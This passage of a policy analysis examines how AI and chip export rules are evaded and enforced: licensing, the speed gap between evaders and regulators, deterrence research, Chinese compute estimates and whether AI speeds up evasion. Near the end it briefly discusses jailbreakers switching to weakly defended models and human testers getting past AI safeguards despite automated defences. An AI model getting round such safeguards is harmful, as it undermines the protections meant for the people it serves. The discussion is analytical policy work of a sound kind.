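Under a licence requirement, applicants can't lawfully act until officials have decided, whereas under an ordinary ban, people can use a workaround while officials decide what to do about it. If officials need 60 days to understand an unfamiliar arrangement, the applicant has to wait, but the delay doesn't add to exposure to risk.

A presumption can have a similar effect. BIS's foundry rules presume that certain advanced chips fall under its strictest controls. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule left foundries with fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status. A front company with a new name is therefore not exempt by default, as it would be under a list.

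The delay also affects lawful users, who are usually the great majority. Suppose 1,000 lawful applicants each wait 60 days at a cost of $1,000 a day, for a total of $60 million. Suppose also that two other applicants would each cause $50 million of damage. If officials stop both, the requirement prevents $100 million of damage and is worthwhile. If they stop only one, it costs more than it saves unless they cut the wait to less than 50 days.

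US drug research gives some idea of how long licensing can delay research. Between 2018 and early 2021, the DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances, though the need for a licence may have deterred unsuitable applicants. The median federal review took about two months, but getting every approval needed to study the most restricted drugs, including approvals from states and universities, could take more than a year.

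Licensing also works only if the evader needs something from someone who checks for a licence. Nvidia or a server maker can refuse to ship without one, which is why smugglers forge documents. Jailbreakers and people running a fork on a home computer don't need such a supplier.

The case for requiring permission is strongest when officials can't undo the action afterwards. An AI company can patch a model on its own servers the day after a problem appears, so a two-month wait before every release might do more harm than it prevents. But only a review before publication could stop the release of open weights.

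## Does the speed gap decide how effective governance can be?

A licence requirement makes applicants wait for the rule-maker. Most other AI rules leave the rule-maker to catch up with the evader, and some people conclude from this that governance can't achieve much. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaders act faster than rule-makers.
2. Nobody can undo the harm that happens before the rule-maker closes a workaround.
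3. Closing one workaround doesn't make the next one more expensive.
4. Rule-makers can't become much faster.
5. Rules therefore prevent only a small share of the harm they target.

Different sources defend different parts of this argument. Kane thought that officials react more slowly than firms, that political pressures keep them slow, and that firms find more and better workarounds the longer a control lasts. The UK AI Security Institute calls the risk from dangerous open weights irreversible. The Lawfare essay that described restriction as unwinnable accepts the conclusion for AI models. For chips, The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes the milder claim that US controls gained time but also pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology.

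### How well the premises hold up

Evaders usually do act faster. Nvidia took at most 17 days to offer the A800, and BIS took 350 to stop it. But a workaround that requires new engineering can be slow. Since 2019 the Dutch government has barred ASML from sending China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Fedasiuk and Torres explain in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese chipmakers instead use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose a chip's most critical layers two, three or four times. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022, about three years after the ban. In 2026 it was still developing a 5-nanometre process.

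Some harm is permanent, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights, but a late rule could partly make up for an earlier speed gap in hardware controls, because hardware needs upkeep. Older lithography machines require specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work itself in China. Fedasiuk and Torres want the US and Dutch governments to end this servicing, which would affect machines that ASML sold years ago. However, the Netherlands would have to agree to a measure that hurts its largest technology company, and Chinese engineers might learn to do the maintenance.

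Closing one route often leaves evaders with a more expensive one. SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs an estimated 40–50% more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and as few as 20% of its chips work. In Kane's terms, the EUV ban raised *A*, the cost of evasion, though Chinese firms have been willing to pay it. Jailbreakers have an easier time, because they can switch from a well-defended model to one with weaker defences. Evaders who know their options start with the route that takes the least money and effort, so closing it leaves them with one that takes at least as much. But the next route may take only slightly more, and new technology can make it easier later.

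The weakest premise is that rule-makers can't become much faster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and held back an Entity List designation for months. Leaks in early November turned the case into a scandal, and about two weeks later, on November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list. Together with the Fable 5 order, this shows that US officials can act within days or weeks when they want to, but an agency with about 500 staff can't treat every case as urgent.

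### Other reasons why rules fail

A rule can fail for reasons that have little to do with speed, and each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What would point to it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow procedure | Officials know the facts and want to act, but must wait for required steps | US bank loophole of the 1980s |
| Political choice | A finished rule or case sits unused, then moves quickly when the politics change | Megaspeed's listing |
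| Low penalties | Offenders carry on after officials catch them | British tax scheme promoters, who faced £5,000 penalties |
| Few staff | Unrelated cases wait in the same queue, and hiring shortens the wait | BIS licence applications |
| Poor information | Officials act soon after they learn of a problem, but learn of it late | Super Micro servers |
| Wrong target | Harm continues even though everyone obeys the rule | Older lithography machines |

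Political choice is the hardest of these to establish from outside, because governments rarely say when they are leaving a loophole open on purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the US government may have had strategic reasons for not regulating Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Renting let the government see what those companies were doing, protected American cloud providers' market share and kept the threat of restrictions available for later negotiations. The government restricted rentals that November, but this doesn't refute the suggestion, because it may have decided to use its leverage then.

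Unclear aims produce similar delays. In January 2026, BIS reopened a path for H200 sales to China while members of Congress were trying to restrict cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the two developments "sent mixed signals" about what the United States wanted. Nobody can measure how late officials are in cutting off Chinese companies' access to this computing power until officials decide whether those companies should have it.

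David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee in June that additions to the Entity List were on track for their lowest total in a decade. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) contrasts this with mounting evidence of smuggling. Either a staff shortage or a decision not to provoke China could explain the drop. The Affiliates Rule helps distinguish between these explanations. It should have suited an understaffed agency, because it covered subsidiaries without anyone having to list them individually. The government suspended it after China threatened retaliation, which points to a political choice.

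A single case can also have more than one cause. The administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 with only an announcement, but BIS didn't formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The decision was political, but slow administrative procedure contributed to the eighteen months of uncertainty that followed.

Faster enforcement achieves almost nothing when a rule has the wrong target. Fedasiuk and Torres write that controls on lithography machines depend on the generation of chip a machine is meant for, or on the use its buyer declares. But SMIC has used a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre ones. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend regulating machines by measurable features, such as how precisely one layer lines up with the next. The Carnegie Endowment points out that selling chips to a company operating inside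 the United States isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to control who rents those chips.

### How much a late response still prevents

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would also require that enough gets through to defeat the rule's purpose before the rule-maker responds. Suppose that without a rule, Chinese companies would buy 1,000,000 advanced chips in a year, and that with it, 200,000 get through before officials close the workarounds. The rule stops 80% of the chips. Responding twice as fast might raise this to 90%, a worthwhile gain but a much smaller one than the gain from having the rule at all.

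Critics tend to notice the 200,000 smuggled chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, for example, points out that chips still reach banned countries through unauthorised channels. Smuggled chips appear in indictments and press reports, but the 800,000 that nobody shipped leave no record. Anyone judging the rule has to estimate what would have happened without it, and that estimate is usually less certain than the count of smuggled chips.

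Whether 200,000 chips are too many depends on what the rule is for. If one company gathered them all at linked sites and each chip performed 4×10^14 useful operations a second, they would complete about 7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or about seven times the compute threshold in California's SB 53. A rule meant to prevent any Chinese company from training a large model could therefore fail even if it stopped 80% of the chips. The same rule would do well if it aimed to limit how many large models Chinese companies can train, or how many customers they can serve.

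The contrast is sharper when a single success is enough to cause the harm, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen. Suppose several groups would each succeed if there were no rule, and the rule has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Groups that try | Chance of at least one success if the rule stops 80% | If it stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |

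A rule that stops 80% of attempts removes most of the risk if one group is trying to cause a catastrophe, but leaves a catastrophe very likely if ten groups are trying. The speed gap therefore matters most where many people are trying and a single success would cause irreversible harm. In those cases, a rule-maker gains more from preventing the first success, through strong safeguards or a review before release, than from responding quickly afterwards.

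### Does punishment have to be quick?

A rule can also work by discouraging people from trying to break it. Since the philosopher Cesare Beccaria wrote about punishment in the eighteenth century, theorists have asked whether its certainty, severity or speed matters most. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not fall significantly at age 18, when penalties rise sharply. California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, but its cost was probably far greater than its benefit.

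Punishment still has to be unpleasant to deter people. In one experiment that Nagin describes, people became much more likely to pay overdue fines when the alternative was a short but nearly certain stay in jail. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research arm, the NIJ, gives the same ranking, but it summarises an earlier essay by Nagin and so isn't independent support. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), Tyler agrees that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most but considers deterrence an expensive way to achieve small gains in compliance.

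Researchers have studied speed much less. Theory doesn't settle whether faster punishment deters more, because people would rather pay a fine later but may want to get a prison sentence over with. The best test comes from speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) uses two sources of variation in how quickly tickets were sent. When the cameras first went into service, administrative problems delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers had the town's software randomly send tickets either within four days or after roughly two to four weeks.

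After receiving a ticket, drivers became 34–44% less likely to speed. The effect lasted, and it was about as large whether the ticket had come quickly or late, contrary to what most of the experts Dušek and Traxler surveyed had expected. But when a ticket took four weeks or more to go out, the share of people who paid on time fell by 7–9%. Drivers also slowed down sooner when tickets came quickly, so in this case a faster response reduced exposure without strengthening the deterrent.

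Other studies give mixed results. *Classical deterrence theory revisited* (Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) compared 41 police areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. Higher detection rates went with less theft and burglary. Quicker court proceedings went with less theft but had no clear effect on burglary, while longer sentences went with less burglary but had no clear effect on theft. In a laboratory experiment, *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* found that immediate punishment and the most delayed punishment deterred people equally well.

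None of this research concerns chip smugglers, and the effect of a speeding ticket that arrives after three months is a poor guide to the effect of a prosecution that takes three years. The Czech study also covers only drivers who received a ticket, so it doesn't show whether those tickets deterred anyone else. But it weakens the assumption that a slow penalty must be useless.

The evidence on companies supports using inspections. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime and found that combinations of measures consistently deterred companies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that deterred them, and not in every type of study. A commentary on that review, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, singles out more frequent inspections, which deter companies by making detection more likely. For AI, this evidence favours surprise visits to data centres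 over larger maximum fines.

### Time limits and distant offenders

Enforcement can be so slow that the legal deadline for bringing a case passes. Authorities have five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export control law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Had 'Discussions' About Increasing Statute of Limitations for Export Violations* (2025). Congress extended the limit for sanctions cases from five years to ten in April 2024, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Not So Fast*. JD Supra notes that the change doesn't cover the Export Control Reform Act, though it may affect some BIS rules that are based on sanctions law.

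Lawmakers proposed the same ten-year limit for export control cases twice in 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mackenzie, 2026) proposed it in the House in June, and *US SB5380* (LegiScan, 2026) records a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in August. The longer limit wouldn't have changed the Super Micro case, in which charges came about 29 months after the alleged scheme began. It would help with schemes that stay hidden longer. If investigators discovered a sale four years after it happened, they would have six years to build a case instead of one.

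Delay makes a fine a weaker deterrent. Suppose a distributor could make $20 million profit on an unlicensed sale worth $100 million, the fine is twice the value of the sale ($200 million), and the distributor discounts future costs by 10% a year. The sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of paying the fine exceeds 11% if it comes after one year, or 16% if it comes after five. Halving the fine would weaken the deterrent more than those four extra years of delay, because it would raise the one-year threshold to 22%.

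Slow but likely punishment could therefore work on an established company, which expects to be in business in five years and has customers and lenders who care about its record. It works less well on the employee who arranged the sale and has since changed jobs, or on a shell company that may have no money left by the time the fine arrives.

US enforcement can also reach some companies abroad. Early and Preble found that the average US sanctions fine on a foreign company rose from $2.6 million under President George W. Bush to $139 million under President Obama. Large foreign banks and manufacturers generally need access to American customers or dollars, so they have reason to settle. A buyer in China with no US business has much less reason to do so, and the Taiwan manager in the Super Micro case remains at large. Detaining the chips or cutting off suppliers is more effective against such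 people than an indictment.

Sanctions officials have moved from many small penalties to a few large ones. CNAS (2019) counts 153 actions against companies in 2003, with an average penalty of $22,858, and 7 in 2018, with an average of $8.2 million. Total penalties rose about sixteenfold while the number of cases fell by 95%. Olson (2026) summarises research by Preble and Early that found that each action deters more when officials pursue prominent firms. This can be reconciled with Nagin's emphasis on certainty, because a famous case may raise the certainty that companies perceive by making many of them feel they could be next. However, more deterrence per action doesn't mean that 7 large cases deter more in total than 153 small ones.

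### Have chip controls constrained Chinese developers?

The controls have limited how much computing power China has. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that US production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1–2% as much. Feith argues for tighter controls, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said publicly that they are short of advanced chips.

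Fedasiuk and Torres expect Chinese factories to be able to print Huawei's target of 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two of them. If Huawei's other chips do too, the target would yield 800,000 finished chips. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, so those 800,000 would be equivalent to 100,000 to 160,000 B300s. That roughly agrees with the earlier estimate, although 1.6 million sounds much larger. Counting chips without adjusting for their power makes China look much closer than it is.

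Slow responses did weaken the chip controls of the United States and its allies. The Netherlands didn't extend its controls to more of the older lithography machines until September 2024, about two years after the first US chip rules, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that they bought close to 90 suitable machines in 2024 alone, enough to support several million 7-nanometre wafers. Most of the roughly 800,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in 2025 also relied on stockpiled wafers, which TSMC had made before US sanctions stopped the supply. The effects of delay in these cases last for years, although the delay came largely from negotiating with allies.

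Rhodium Group modelled the effects of two US policies. The looser one would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the government would enforce its rules on smuggling and rentals and withdraw H200 licences. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027 would be 6 under the looser policy and 12 under the stricter one. If American capacity were the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have half as much computing power under the stricter policy. By 2030 the result would also depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

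| US policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 17 | 5 |

The stricter policy makes the American lead 3.4 times as large as the looser policy does if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 1.7 times as large if it grows quickly. Closing workarounds therefore helps less if China can make its own chips, so rules on chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run than rules on chips. These are scenarios, but they suggest that leaks considerably weaken the controls without cancelling their effect.

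Sceptics reply that the controls themselves drive that production. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter rules would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable US export controls. This shows that Beijing pursues self-reliance anyway, though controls could still add to the effort. A more telling case is the H200, which China had not received by April 2026, months after the United States agreed to allow sales. Feith thinks resistance from Beijing may be part of the reason. If so, relaxing the controls wouldn't necessarily restore the dependence that Huang wanted.

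The effect of export controls on Chinese AI models is harder to see than the effect on chips. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trail closed ones by only about four to seven months in hacking, even though Chinese companies have far less computing power. Distillation and more efficient training may explain part of this. A chip shortage also limits how many people a company can serve, which benchmark scores don't measure. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. The evidence that controls can delay China is stronger than the evidence that they can't secure a lasting lead, since much depends on whether Chinese factories can raise their yields.

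### Does AI speed up evaders more than rule-makers?

AI models are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest measurements by METR, an evaluation group that rates each task by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed that the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, and the November 2026 update found some abilities still improving exponentially. If the original pace continues, a rule-maker that reviews a rule once a year will find at each review that models can do tasks eight times as long as at the previous one.

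Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This difference tends to favour evaders. Someone attempting a jailbreak or looking for a software flaw learns at once whether an attempt worked. A company repairing a safeguard can also check much of its work automatically. But a government has to judge whether a rule is fair, persuade other agencies and negotiate with allies, none of which can be checked automatically.

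Suppose an evader finds a new workaround every 10 days, and 9 of those days are technical work that AI can do. A company also takes 10 days to respond, including 9 days of technical work. A government takes 100 days, with 40 spent on technical work and 60 on reaching agreement. AI then makes all the technical work ten times as fast. Little's law gives the average number of workarounds open at once.

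| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a new workaround | 10 days | 1.9 days |
| Company's response time | 10 days | 1.9 days |
| Workarounds open against the company | 1 | 1 |
| Government's response time | 100 days | 64 days |
| Workarounds open against the government | 10 | 34 |

The government is faster than before but still worse off, because workarounds now appear five times as often. The company has kept pace with them. The example applies to evasion that happens entirely on computers. AI can forge a smuggler's paperwork, but it can't get a server through customs much faster.

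Evidence on automated defence fits this pattern so far. Language models can generate training data that blocks variants of a known jailbreak, and OpenAI's automated search found jailbreaks before launch, but human testers still got past the safeguards. Defenders have gained most in making technical repairs to their own systems, and there is no comparable evidence that AI has sped up government decisions.

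AI companies are also getting faster at building the models that rule-makers have to oversee. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR report, in which METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. AI research tools can also help a company improve its safeguards, but each more capable model raises the harm that a jailbreak could do in a given time. If that harm doubles, the company has to halve its response time, or halve the use of each jailbreak, to keep the expected damage the same.
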